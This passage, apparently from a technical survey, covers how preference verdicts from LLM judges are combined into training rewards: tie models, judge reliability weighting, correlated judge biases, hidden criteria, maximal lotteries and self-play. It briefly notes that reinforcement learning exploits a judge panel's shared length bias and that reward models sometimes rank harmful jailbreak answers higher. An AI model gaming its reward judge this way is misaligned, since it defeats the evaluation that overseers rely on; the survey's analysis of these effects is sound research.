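However, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that tie rates between pairs of models in Chatbot Arena fell as the winning margin grew, with a correlation of −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for close pairs. In the median pair with at least 200 decided votes, the stronger model won about 82% of them, and the tie models predict a clearer decline in ties at gaps of that size. The overall tie rate is also far below the 30–40% in Tang and colleagues' data, so the two studies may define ties differently.

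I don't think the leaderboard result justifies dropping a judge's ties, but it does suggest caution about using one tie parameter for every prompt. An easy prompt will produce more ties than a hard one even if the judge's threshold stays the same.

### Training on tied preferences

Developers have often discarded ties from preference training data. Meta's Llama 3 team, for instance, left out pairs of similar responses. In 2024, two groups tested whether keeping ties was better, both using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

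Chen and colleagues created artificial ties in a translation task by sampling 32 translations of each sentence and scoring them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Performance fell when they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation labelled as the winner. It did not fall when they replaced Bradley–Terry with Rao–Kupper or Davidson. The results were then about as good as those from training on clear pairs alone, and the model stayed closer to its starting point.

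That is a modest gain over dropping ties, but the models did learn to recognize them. With one setting, a model trained only on clear pairs identified 33% of unseen tied pairs under the Rao–Kupper rule, while the Rao–Kupper version identified 72%. However, the Rao–Kupper version was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75% compared with 87%.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to find ties in a dataset of over 160,000 human preferences. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, so the count depended heavily on the judge. Models trained with Rao–Kupper did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose, and clearly beat it when all the data were ties. But ordinary DPO was a weak baseline in that case, because it was trained on winners chosen between responses that the judge had labelled as equal.

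Their correction for hidden ties is more relevant to judges that must pick a winner. During training, it removes the shrinkage given by the formula above, without needing tie labels. A model trained this way won 54 to 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO, depending on the evaluator. They chose the threshold, $\nu = 5$, based on a smaller model's accuracy on test data, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

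*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the same Rao–Kupper model to groups of responses. It runs a tournament among a language model's moral arguments, fits scores to the wins and ties, and uses those scores, minus a length penalty, as rewards. A prior keeps the score finite when an argument wins or loses every match. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. The method doesn't divide this by the standard deviation, so larger gaps between rewards have a larger effect on training. With two responses and no length penalty, the 5–1–4 record would give advantages of ±1.10, compared with ±1.61 if the ties were dropped and ±0.85 if they counted as half-wins.

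### Fewer cycles by deciding less

Ties also affect the consistency measures used to choose a judge. In *Voting with the Graph*, the prompt that produced the fewest cycles was also the least accurate, which Liu and colleagues attribute to more ties.

The wording of the prompts supports this explanation. P4, the most cautious prompt, lists the same criteria as P3 and differs mainly in its closing instructions. It replaces P3's instruction to find a winner whenever possible with instructions to choose one only with absolute confidence and to call a tie whenever there is any doubt ("Better Tie Than Misjudge"). The cycle rate fell from 5.7% with P3 to 2.3% with P4, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 76.8%.

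The lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the judge made more wrong choices. The paper defines accuracy in two ways. In a figure caption, accuracy excludes ties, but the published procedure counts every comparison and gives credit only when the judge picks the right winner. The second definition counts a tie as a miss, so accuracy falls whenever a correct verdict becomes a tie. This seems the more likely explanation for the drop, because it would be strange for a judge to become less accurate on the comparisons where it was told to be certain.

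The ties probably didn't fall at random either. To cut the cycle rate this much at random, P4 would have to turn roughly a quarter of P3's verdicts into ties, and accuracy would fall to about 61% if ties count as misses. The smaller actual drop suggests that many ties replaced uncertain verdicts, or that most were between rejected responses, which the accuracy figure ignores.

P4's caution and low accuracy didn't appear to harm training. With win rates as rewards, P4 led to a score of 51.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.2 to 51.2 for the other three prompts. It also came first with Elo rewards. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so they don't show that P4 is better.

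A low cycle rate can therefore come from good judgment or from calling ties instead of picking winners. A fairer comparison would report each prompt's tie rate and count cycles only among sets of three responses where the judge picked a winner in every pair.

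## Several judges, several criteria: whose noise is it?

All the rules so far treat the ten rankings as repeated answers from one source. But the rankings in Example 1 could have arisen in at least three ways. One judge may have made random mistakes. There may have been two judges, one that returned ABC on all six of its calls and one that returned BCA on all four of its calls. Or one judge may have ranked the responses six times for accuracy and four times for style.

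With two sources, we have to decide how much each should count. If the ABC source has weight $\lambda$ and the BCA source $1-\lambda$, the weighted win rates are

$$w_A = \lambda, \qquad w_B = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad w_C = \frac{1-\lambda}{2}.$$

A gets the highest reward only if $\lambda$ is above 2/3. Pooling the ten rankings sets $\lambda$ to 0.6, but with two judges that number only reflects how many times the team called each one, or with two criteria, how often it asked about each.

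| Reading of Example 1 | Weight on ABC | Advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with random error | 0.6 | +0.46, +0.93, −1.39 |
| Two equally reliable judges | 0.5 | 0, +1.22, −1.22 |
| Two judges, only the first reliable | 1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Two judges, only the second reliable | 0 | −1.22, +1.22, 0 |
| Two criteria, accuracy worth four times style | 0.8 | +1.02, +0.34, −1.36 |

A team can rule out some of these readings by storing the judge's name and the criterion with every ranking. If all ten rankings came from one model and one prompt, repeating the ranking separately for accuracy and for style can again help distinguish conflicting criteria from random error.

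Repeated rankings don't help us choose between two judges that each always give the same ranking. For that we need reference labels, or evidence from how the judges behave elsewhere.

### A reliability parameter for each judge

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, infer each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone. Their model, BT-sigma, adds one number per judge to Bradley–Terry. It works as follows:

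1. Every judge $k$ gives a probability that response $i$ is better than response $j$, for every pair and in both orders. Averaging the two orders gives $p_{ij}^{(k)}$.
2. Each response has one score $s_i$, which all judges share, and each judge has a scale $\sigma_k$. The model predicts that judge $k$ prefers $i$ with probability $\sigma\big((s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k\big)$, where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is still the logistic function.
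3. The fit finds the scores and scales that maximize

$$L = \prod_k \prod_{i<j} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma_k}\right)^{p_{ij}^{(k)}} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{\sigma_k}\right)^{1 - p_{ij}^{(k)}}.$$

A probability of 0.7 therefore counts as seven-tenths of a win. Differentiating the log-likelihood shows how the judges influence the scores. At the best fit, every response $i$ satisfies

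$$\sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k} \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ p_{ij}^{(k)} - \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma_k}\right) \right] = 0,$$

so a judge's evidence counts in proportion to $1/\sigma_k$. The scale itself is small when the judge's probabilities rise steeply with the shared score gaps. If a judge contradicts the shared order, the model can only fit it with predictions near 50%, which means a large $\sigma_k$ and little influence. A timid judge that orders every pair correctly but never goes above 55% also gets a large $\sigma_k$.

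With one judge, the scale $\sigma_k$ has no meaning, because doubling both it and every score leaves the predictions unchanged. If all judges have the same scale, the model gives the same result as averaging their probabilities and fitting Bradley–Terry once.

Qian and colleagues tested eight small judges, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on summaries (SummEval) and chat replies (Topical-Chat). The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four criteria.

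| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of raw probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-sigma | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B), Bradley–Terry | 50.4 | 59.4 |

BT-sigma beats plain averaging by more than five points on both datasets, but most of that gain probably has nothing to do with reliability. The reliability parameters add 1.1 and 1.3 points. The judges compared every pair, and in that case Bradley–Terry must give the same order as the average win probability. The four-point gap between the first two rows must therefore have another cause, probably that the paper corrects position bias before every Bradley–Terry fit but uses the raw probabilities for its plain average.

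The best single judge does about as well as the whole panel. With the probabilities reduced to wins and losses, Gemma alone reached 63.7 on Topical-Chat, against 60.2 for BT-sigma. A team without human labels wouldn't know in advance to pick Gemma, but the fitted scales offer some guidance. Across the eight judges, $1/\sigma_k$ had a correlation of 72% with judge quality on SummEval and 67% on Topical-Chat. It tracked consistency more closely, with correlations of 90% and 93% with the share of triples that contain no cycle.

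Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, study nearly the same model for plain wins and losses, with a sensitivity $\gamma_k = 1/\sigma_k$. They prove that the data determine the scores and sensitivities, apart from a shift and a common scale, if at least two items differ in quality. They also warn that ignoring differences between judges can make a wrong ranking look more certain as data accumulate. In their simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from a model that treated all judges alike missed the true scores more often as they added comparisons.

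This error affects the gaps more than the order. If every judge follows the same scores and sees all pairs equally often, the pooled chance of preferring a response still rises with its quality, so the pooled win rates give the right order with enough comparisons. Weighting the judges then mainly saves calls and corrects the sizes of the rewards. But it is a strong assumption that all judges follow the same scores, and Xu and colleagues stress that $\gamma_k$ measures sensitivity to the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness.

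### When judges disagree systematically

Suppose A is correct but terse code, B is polished code with a subtle fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert ranks them ABC, and two general-purpose judges rank them BAC. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what a single reliability parameter can't capture. The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, and each generalist does so 15% of the time. When the judges' comparisons are pooled, A beats B only 31% of the time, and more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. Adjusting the judges' sensitivities doesn't help, because a positive sensitivity can widen or narrow the gaps in the shared ranking but can't reverse any part of it.

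Their model adds a term for structured disagreement. In its simplest form, judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ with log-odds

$$\gamma_k(\mu_i - \mu_j) + u_k(v_i - v_j).$$

Here $\mu$ is the consensus score, $v$ is a direction on which the judges disagree, such as correctness against polish, and $u_k$ is judge $k$'s position along it. To keep the parts separate, the model requires the $u_k$ to sum to zero, the $\gamma_k$ to average 1, and $v$ to be uncorrelated with $\mu$.

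These constraints make $\mu$ the unweighted average of the judges' own scores, so two generalists still outvote one expert. In the example, the consensus order is BAC, and GRPO would give B an advantage of +1.22 and A an advantage of zero. The expert's own scores would give A +0.93 and B +0.46. The model shows this disagreement, but the team has to decide whose scores to train on.

The extra term improves predictions. On held-out comparisons between AI models in Chatbot Arena data, Yu and colleagues predicted 65% of verdicts correctly, while the sensitivity-only and pooled models each predicted 58%. Their model beat the better of those two by 6 and 8 points on two other public datasets, but by only 1 point on a fourth, private dataset. They also simulated nine judges, six reliable on mathematics and three on coding, and hid the subject of each comparison. Their model recovered the right ranking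 in 48 of 50 runs, the sensitivity-only model did so in 35, and the pooled model in none. But their model needs repeated comparisons from each judge, and with three responses it can represent only one direction of disagreement.

If labels are available, they can be used to choose which judges to follow. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, gave ten judges one criterion each, such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained small models to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive. A neural network explained 57.8% of the variation in the ratings, and a model that adds up one curve per judge explained 57.5%, compared with 49.8% for the average of the judges' scores on a fixed scale.

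This overstates the benefit for GRPO. More than half of the gain appears to come from fitting a straight line to the average, because the linear versions reached 54.4%. A rising straight line doesn't change the order of the responses, and it doesn't change their advantages once GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Each rating came from one randomly chosen character, and the combiner didn't know which. When Sprejer and colleagues trained it to predict the average rating from all 14 characters instead, the share of variance it explained rose to 69.5%. So part of the apparent noise was disagreement between characters with different tastes. Random noise in the labels did little damage, but systematic distortions did more, as we would expect of a method that treats its labels as correct.

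### Merging weak judges into one graph

Another approach gives the judges no individual parameters. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues draw an arrow from winner to loser for each judge's verdict and add up the arrows' weights across judges. They then remove a set of arrows with a small total weight so that no cycle remains, and rank each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

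In a test of the method on five benchmarks, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers per question and three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose the best. The average score was 57.0, compared with 53.1 when Qwen2-72B was the judge, or 55.0 after removing the cycles from its verdicts. Majority voting among the three small judges scored 53.7, and merging their graphs without removing cycles scored 54.9, so merging the graphs and removing the cycles both helped.

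An exact version of this method would remove the smallest possible weight, which makes it the Kemeny rule on the pooled comparisons. Hu and colleagues use a faster approximation. When no response wins or loses all its comparisons, the approximation next places the one with the largest surplus of wins over losses. That surplus is Borda's criterion, so the approximation can pick a different winner from the Kemeny rule. In Example 1, the surplus is 8 for B and 4 for A, so the approximation returns BAC instead of the Kemeny order ABC. Training groups are small enough to use the exact calculation.

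The paper proves that merging recovers the true order with high probability as judges are added, provided that the judges err independently and each reverses a true preference less than half the time.

### Three judges, two with the same bias

Suppose the true order is ABC, A and C are equally long, and B is shorter. Judge 1 responds to quality, while Judges 2 and 3 respond only to length.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
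|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Judges 2 and 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Every judge here fits Bradley–Terry perfectly and produces no cycles, so the usual consistency checks find nothing wrong. The rewards depend on how we combine them:

| Method | Advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Judge 1 alone | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Plain average of win rates | +1.20, −1.25, +0.05 |
| BT-sigma | +0.71, −1.41, +0.71 |

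BT-sigma does worse than plain averaging. Its best fit uses the length scores, which fit two judges exactly, and $\sigma_1$ grows without limit, so the only good judge loses all its influence. C, the worst response, then gets the same reward as A. The model of Yu and colleagues gives the same order as the plain average, but its estimate of the good judge's sensitivity to the consensus is also lower, at 0.69 against 1.16 for the other two. In their stress test, a biased source with about as many comparisons as the whole original panel badly disrupted all the methods. Their model's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the original ranking on one dataset, but only 0.17 and 0.23 on two others, and much of the ranking was reversed on the fourth.

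Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority of 100 human answers as the correct label. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

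The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or with a standard model of annotator errors, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. These questions are unusually contentious, but Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, on a pairwise preference benchmark.

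To combine judges' verdicts, we need to know which errors they share as well as how accurate each judge is. Suppose judge 1 is right 80% of the time and prefers A, while judges 2 and 3 are each right 70% of the time and prefer B. If we treat them as independent, the odds are $(7/3)^2 : 4$, or about 1.4 to 1, in favour of B. But if judge 3 always copies judge 2, their shared verdict counts only once, and the odds become about 1.7 to 1 in favour of A. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that the error from assuming independence needn't disappear as the panel grows. In its model, each judge is better than chance, but sometimes they all agree on the wrong answer, and a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

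Some methods try to separate quality from shared bias. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences such as length. By default, it assumes that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share. In the example above, length causes the strongest shared variation, so the method would probably label length as quality. When that assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which part of the mixture is quality.

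In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) consider judges whose scores combine two independent, equally strong influences, quality and a surface feature. They prove that swapping or mixing the two roles leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited data from ordinary judging can't show which influence is quality.

Their remedy is to rewrite a response so that only the suspect feature changes, and have the same judges score it again. If we pad B with harmless filler, judge 1 should hardly react, while judges 2 and 3 will raise its score. The method collects these score changes in a matrix $G$, reduces the parts of the scores that move with them, and chooses weights $w$ that maximize

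$$\frac{\text{variance of } w^\top x \text{ across responses}}{w^\top G w + \rho \lVert w \rVert^2},$$

where $x$ holds the judges' adjusted scores for one response and $\rho$ limits how extreme the weights become. It favours judges whose scores distinguish between responses but change little after a rewrite.

It beat every other method tested on 11 of 12 datasets. Compared with the strongest alternative on each, it reduced the average error on scoring tasks by 7.4% and raised accuracy on the others by 2.2 points. It used 32 rewritten pairs per feature, though eight were enough for most of the gain on scoring tasks. Shin and Sala tuned the method on labelled validation data, so it still relies on some human judgment. It also corrects only the biases that the rewrites expose, and a rewrite that accidentally improves the response would make it ignore real quality. The rewrites still seem worthwhile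 for a training team, because reinforcement learning will exploit any length bias that the panel shares.

### Hidden criteria

Example 1 is harder to read in terms of two criteria if nobody recorded which criterion each ranking used. The criterion is then what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, and fitting one score per response amounts to a Borda count over the contexts.

Their analysis also explains how the Borda count differs from average utility. Average utility is the mean over contexts $z$ of $u(a, z)$, the value of response $a$ in context $z$. Before averaging, the Borda count replaces each utility with the share of responses that score lower in the same context, so a response slightly better than its rivals gets the same credit as one that is far better.

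The two agree if the context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, which is close to assuming one judge with random error. Otherwise they can differ, even when the response with the higher average utility wins most comparisons in every pair. This happens in the earlier example, where A's impression was 10 in six calls and 3 in the other four, while B stayed at 5 and C at 4.

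No other rule can fix this from comparisons alone. If we change A's impressions from 10 to 5.5 and from 3 to 0, the ten rankings stay the same, but A's average falls to 3.3 and it becomes the worst response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

What we can estimate is how much a response's score varies. Their *distributional preference learning* gives each response a mean $\mu_a$ and its own standard deviation $\tau_a$, so that

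$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\tau_a^2 + \tau_b^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each response, and it fits Example 1 much better than the earlier models. If B is just above C, both near zero with almost no spread, and A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, then A ranks above both 60% of the time and below both 40% of the time. This reproduces the six ABC and four BCA rankings almost exactly.

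Unlike Bradley–Terry, the fitted means put A first, because a normal curve is symmetric and so the response with the higher mean wins most comparisons. A cautious team might instead reward each response by its 10th percentile, which is about −1.0 for A and close to zero for the others, so A comes last. The right choice of reward depends on how much we mind the judge calls in which A does badly, and the spread alone can't settle that.

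Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on human preferences in which half the labels favored the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. They measured the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. With the version above, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture, so the measure detected the conflict.

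They then gave the reward models pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the 1st percentile of each estimated distribution as the score reduced this to 20% with normal distributions and 13% with a more flexible distribution, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. The gain came from using the low percentile, since using the means of the same distributions put the harmful answer ahead slightly more often than the ordinary model did.

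Estimating a spread reliably takes much more data than estimating a mean, and ten rankings of one group are too few. Estimating the spread makes most sense for a reward model trained on many prompts, when the criterion was never recorded and an occasional very bad response matters more than a slightly lower average. If the team can still change the judge's prompt, it is simpler to have the judge rank the responses separately for accuracy and style, and then choose $\lambda$ explicitly.

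## When cycles are real: lotteries and games in place of a single score

A judge that combines two criteria with a fixed weight $\lambda$ cannot produce cycles, but one that counts wins across criteria, or changes the weights from pair to pair, can keep producing the same cycle no matter how many times we call it. No consensus order or latent score describes such a judge correctly.

### The case against a fixed score

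The argument has three steps:

1. A score implies an order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C.
2. A real cycle has no such order. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward matching it would need $s_A > s_B$, $s_B > s_C$ and $s_C > s_A$ all at once.
3. Every score therefore gets at least one of the three preferences backwards, and training towards the highest score leads to a response that another response beats.

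In Example 2, the win rates put A first and C last. If training made the model always write A, a rival model that always wrote C would beat it in 60% of comparisons.

The first step is arithmetic, but the second assumes that the cycle is real. Many cycles probably aren't, and the one in Example 2 depends entirely on C's narrow 6–4 win over A. The third step assumes that the scores stay fixed during training. If we recalculate the reward as the model changes, each response can still get one number at every training step, but the order of the responses can change during the run. Most of the methods below rely on this.

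### Solving for the lottery

If no single response beats all the others, we can look for a mixture that no response beats. We can set this up as a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the judge picks the winner. Player 1's payoff for naming $i$ against $j$ is the margin $Y_{ij} = (n_{ij} - n_{ji})/N$, and player 2's is $-Y_{ij}$. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both players have the same options and the same payoff rule.

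A *maximal lottery* gives each response $i$ a probability $p_i$ such that

$$\sum_i p_i Y_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } j.$$

A player who draws responses from this lottery wins at least half the time on average, whatever response the opponent picks. If both players use the lottery, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that the lottery requires only the pairwise table, and that one always exists by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It is therefore also called the von Neumann winner. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn.

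We can solve a three-way cycle by hand. Let $x$ be A's margin over B, $y$ B's margin over C, and $z$ C's margin over A. The lottery must break even against each response:

$$p_C z = p_B x, \qquad p_A x = p_C y, \qquad p_B y = p_A z$$

The solution is $p_A : p_B : p_C = y : z : x$, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*. In Example 2, the margins are $x = 0.4$, $y = 0.4$ and $z = 0.2$, and the lottery is

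$$p_A = 0.4, \qquad p_B = 0.2, \qquad p_C = 0.4.$$

C has the lowest win rate but gets twice B's probability because it is the response that beats A. Without C, a mixture of A and B would shift towards A, which beats B, and would then lose to C. B is needed only to keep C from taking over, and a little of B is enough because C's lead over A is small. To check the result, C wins 60% against A, 30% against B and 50% against itself, so its average against the lottery is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. A and B also average exactly 0.5.

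In Example 1, A beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it all the weight, even though B has a better average position. For larger groups, a standard linear program finds the lottery, and this takes almost no time for 16 responses.

Maximizing a fixed reward can't produce the lottery in Example 2. Swamy and colleagues prove this for lotteries of the same form, where two responses have equal probabilities above one third and the third response has the rest. With three responses, maximizing a reward produces either one winner or an even tie between two or three of them. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model allows uneven mixtures, but Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward. The Bradley–Terry scores put B above C, so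 training on them from equal starting probabilities could never make C more likely than B.

### A reward that moves with the model

Nobody can write out a lottery over every response that a language model might produce. The model is already a lottery, though, because it samples its responses at random. The usual name for its distribution over responses to a prompt is its *policy*, $\pi$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore applied the game to whole policies. They look for

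$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Their judge is a preference model, which reads two responses together and returns the probability that the first is better. It can start out as a prompted language model and then learn from human comparisons.

The formula seems to call for two models trained against each other, which takes a lot of memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two players who start from the same policy and follow the same update rule stay identical forever, so we can train a single model against itself. They call the method *self-play preference optimization* (SPO). The reward for response $y$ is its win rate against the current policy:

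$$w_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

In its simplest form, the update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta w_t(y)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

A team that runs GRPO with win rates from each fresh group is already close to this. The other responses in the group come from the current policy, so the win rate within the group estimates $w_t(y)$. The opponents change as the policy changes, which affects the outcome over a whole run. Suppose A, B and C are three kinds of response the model can write. The table shows each one's win rate against different mixtures.

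| Current mixture of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example 1:** equal shares | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| **Example 2:** equal shares | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In Example 1, training first reinforces B, the Borda winner, most. But B leads because it always beats C, and C is becoming rarer. Once C makes up less than 20% of responses, A has the highest win rate, and training favours A from then on. So if we keep sampling new groups, the same reward that first favoured the Borda winner ends up favouring A, the Condorcet winner.

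In Example 2, A gains at first. When A dominates, C has the highest reward, and when C dominates, B does. All three rewards are equal when the mixture is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, which is the maximal lottery. The lottery's probabilities would make bad rewards, because fixed rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would give advantages of +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71 and push B out of the mixture. Near the equilibrium, the true differences in reward disappear, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the remaining noise into full-sized advantages.

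A model that follows the win rates may keep circling around the lottery instead of settling on it. The guarantee that Swamy and colleagues prove is for the average of all the policies along the way. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) contrasts this with Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, whose last policy converges. Nash-MD makes the model compete against a mixture of itself and the reference model it started from:

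$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1-m} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^m$$

It converges to the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which both players are penalized for moving away from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes how the mixing weight $m$ in a practical version changes the opponent. The model plays against itself at $m = 0$ and against a fixed opponent at $m = 1$, where each response's win rate is again a fixed score and cycles have no effect.

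Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on small problems and simulated robots, not on language models. In a test with three options and three groups of raters whose combined preferences formed a cycle, self-play found the lottery almost exactly for a range of group sizes, whereas a reward model usually settled on a single option. In another test, a four-legged robot moved on a plane, and the preferences always favoured a position slightly further round a circle. The robot learned to keep moving in full circles, as the symmetry of the preferences requires.

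The reward model in that test kept learning from new comparisons during training, which made it behave more like self-play. When the team froze it partway through, results got worse. So if the judge's cycles are real, a reward model trained once on old comparisons is the riskiest choice.

### Embeddings that can represent a cycle

A separate preference model has to read every pair, which means 120 calls for 16 responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a way to read each response once and still represent cycles. Their *General Preference Model* gives each response a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

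$$s(i \succ j) = v_{i1} v_{j2} - v_{i2} v_{j1}.$$

Swapping the responses changes only the formula's sign, so the model has no position bias. The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. Each response therefore beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

Three vectors reproduce Example 2:

$$v_A = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_B = (0,\ 0.85), \qquad v_C = (-1,\ -0.41)$$

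The log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which correspond to win probabilities of 70%, 70% and 60%. The vectors point at 0, 90 and about 202 degrees, so they surround the origin, which makes the cycle possible. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every vector is $(s_i, 1)$. The points then lie on a line that passes to one side of the origin, so they can't surround it and a cycle is impossible.

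With enough dimensions, the model can represent any table of preferences. The team built artificial cycles from a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted every comparison in these cycles correctly, while Bradley–Terry scored 50 to 63%. Because Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single score, it can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or about 67%, though the paper compares its result to guessing.

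The benefit for training is less clear. The team trained a language model with each kind of preference model and measured how often its answers beat those of GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval. The General Preference Model led to a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons (two sizes of preference model, two algorithms and three rounds of training), but also to longer answers. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. In the most extreme case, answers averaged 3,249 tokens with the General Preference Model and 1,969 with Bradley–Terry. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from the evaluator's bias toward long answers.

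In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a limit on which preferences this geometry can represent. Suppose we add to Example 2 a response D that is clearly better than A, B and C. In two dimensions, D can beat only the responses in the half-turn ahead of it. The vectors for A, B and C surround the origin, so they can't all fit in one half-turn, and the model must either break the cycle or let one of the three beat D. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle is complex enough to cause the same problem.

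Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the vectors:

$$s(i \succ j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j$$

Transposing the matrix $W$ changes its sign, so the second term can represent cycles. A large enough $r_D$ puts D above every item in a cycle. The two terms resemble the score and cyclic parts of the Hodge decomposition, although in practice the vectors also capture some of the ordinary ranking.

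On RewardBench 2, a test of whether a model can find the right answer among four, the hybrid built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for Bradley–Terry and 70.08% for the General Preference Model. These differences are small, and most of the test's questions can be answered with a single score, so the results provide little evidence about real cycles.

Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid for three rounds of self-play, giving the cyclic term no weight in the first round, 29% in the second and 42% in the third. The resulting model won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.9% for Bradley–Terry, both without such a schedule. It seems useful to learn clear quality differences first and cycles later.

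### Several criteria, each with its own cycles

In *Back to Blackwell*, splitting a checklist into separate items reduced the judge's cycles, but some remained within single items. A team could handle those cycles by averaging the items with fixed weights and using self-play on the result, but a model could then make up for failing one item by excelling at another. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that does reasonably well on every item, which this method doesn't guarantee.

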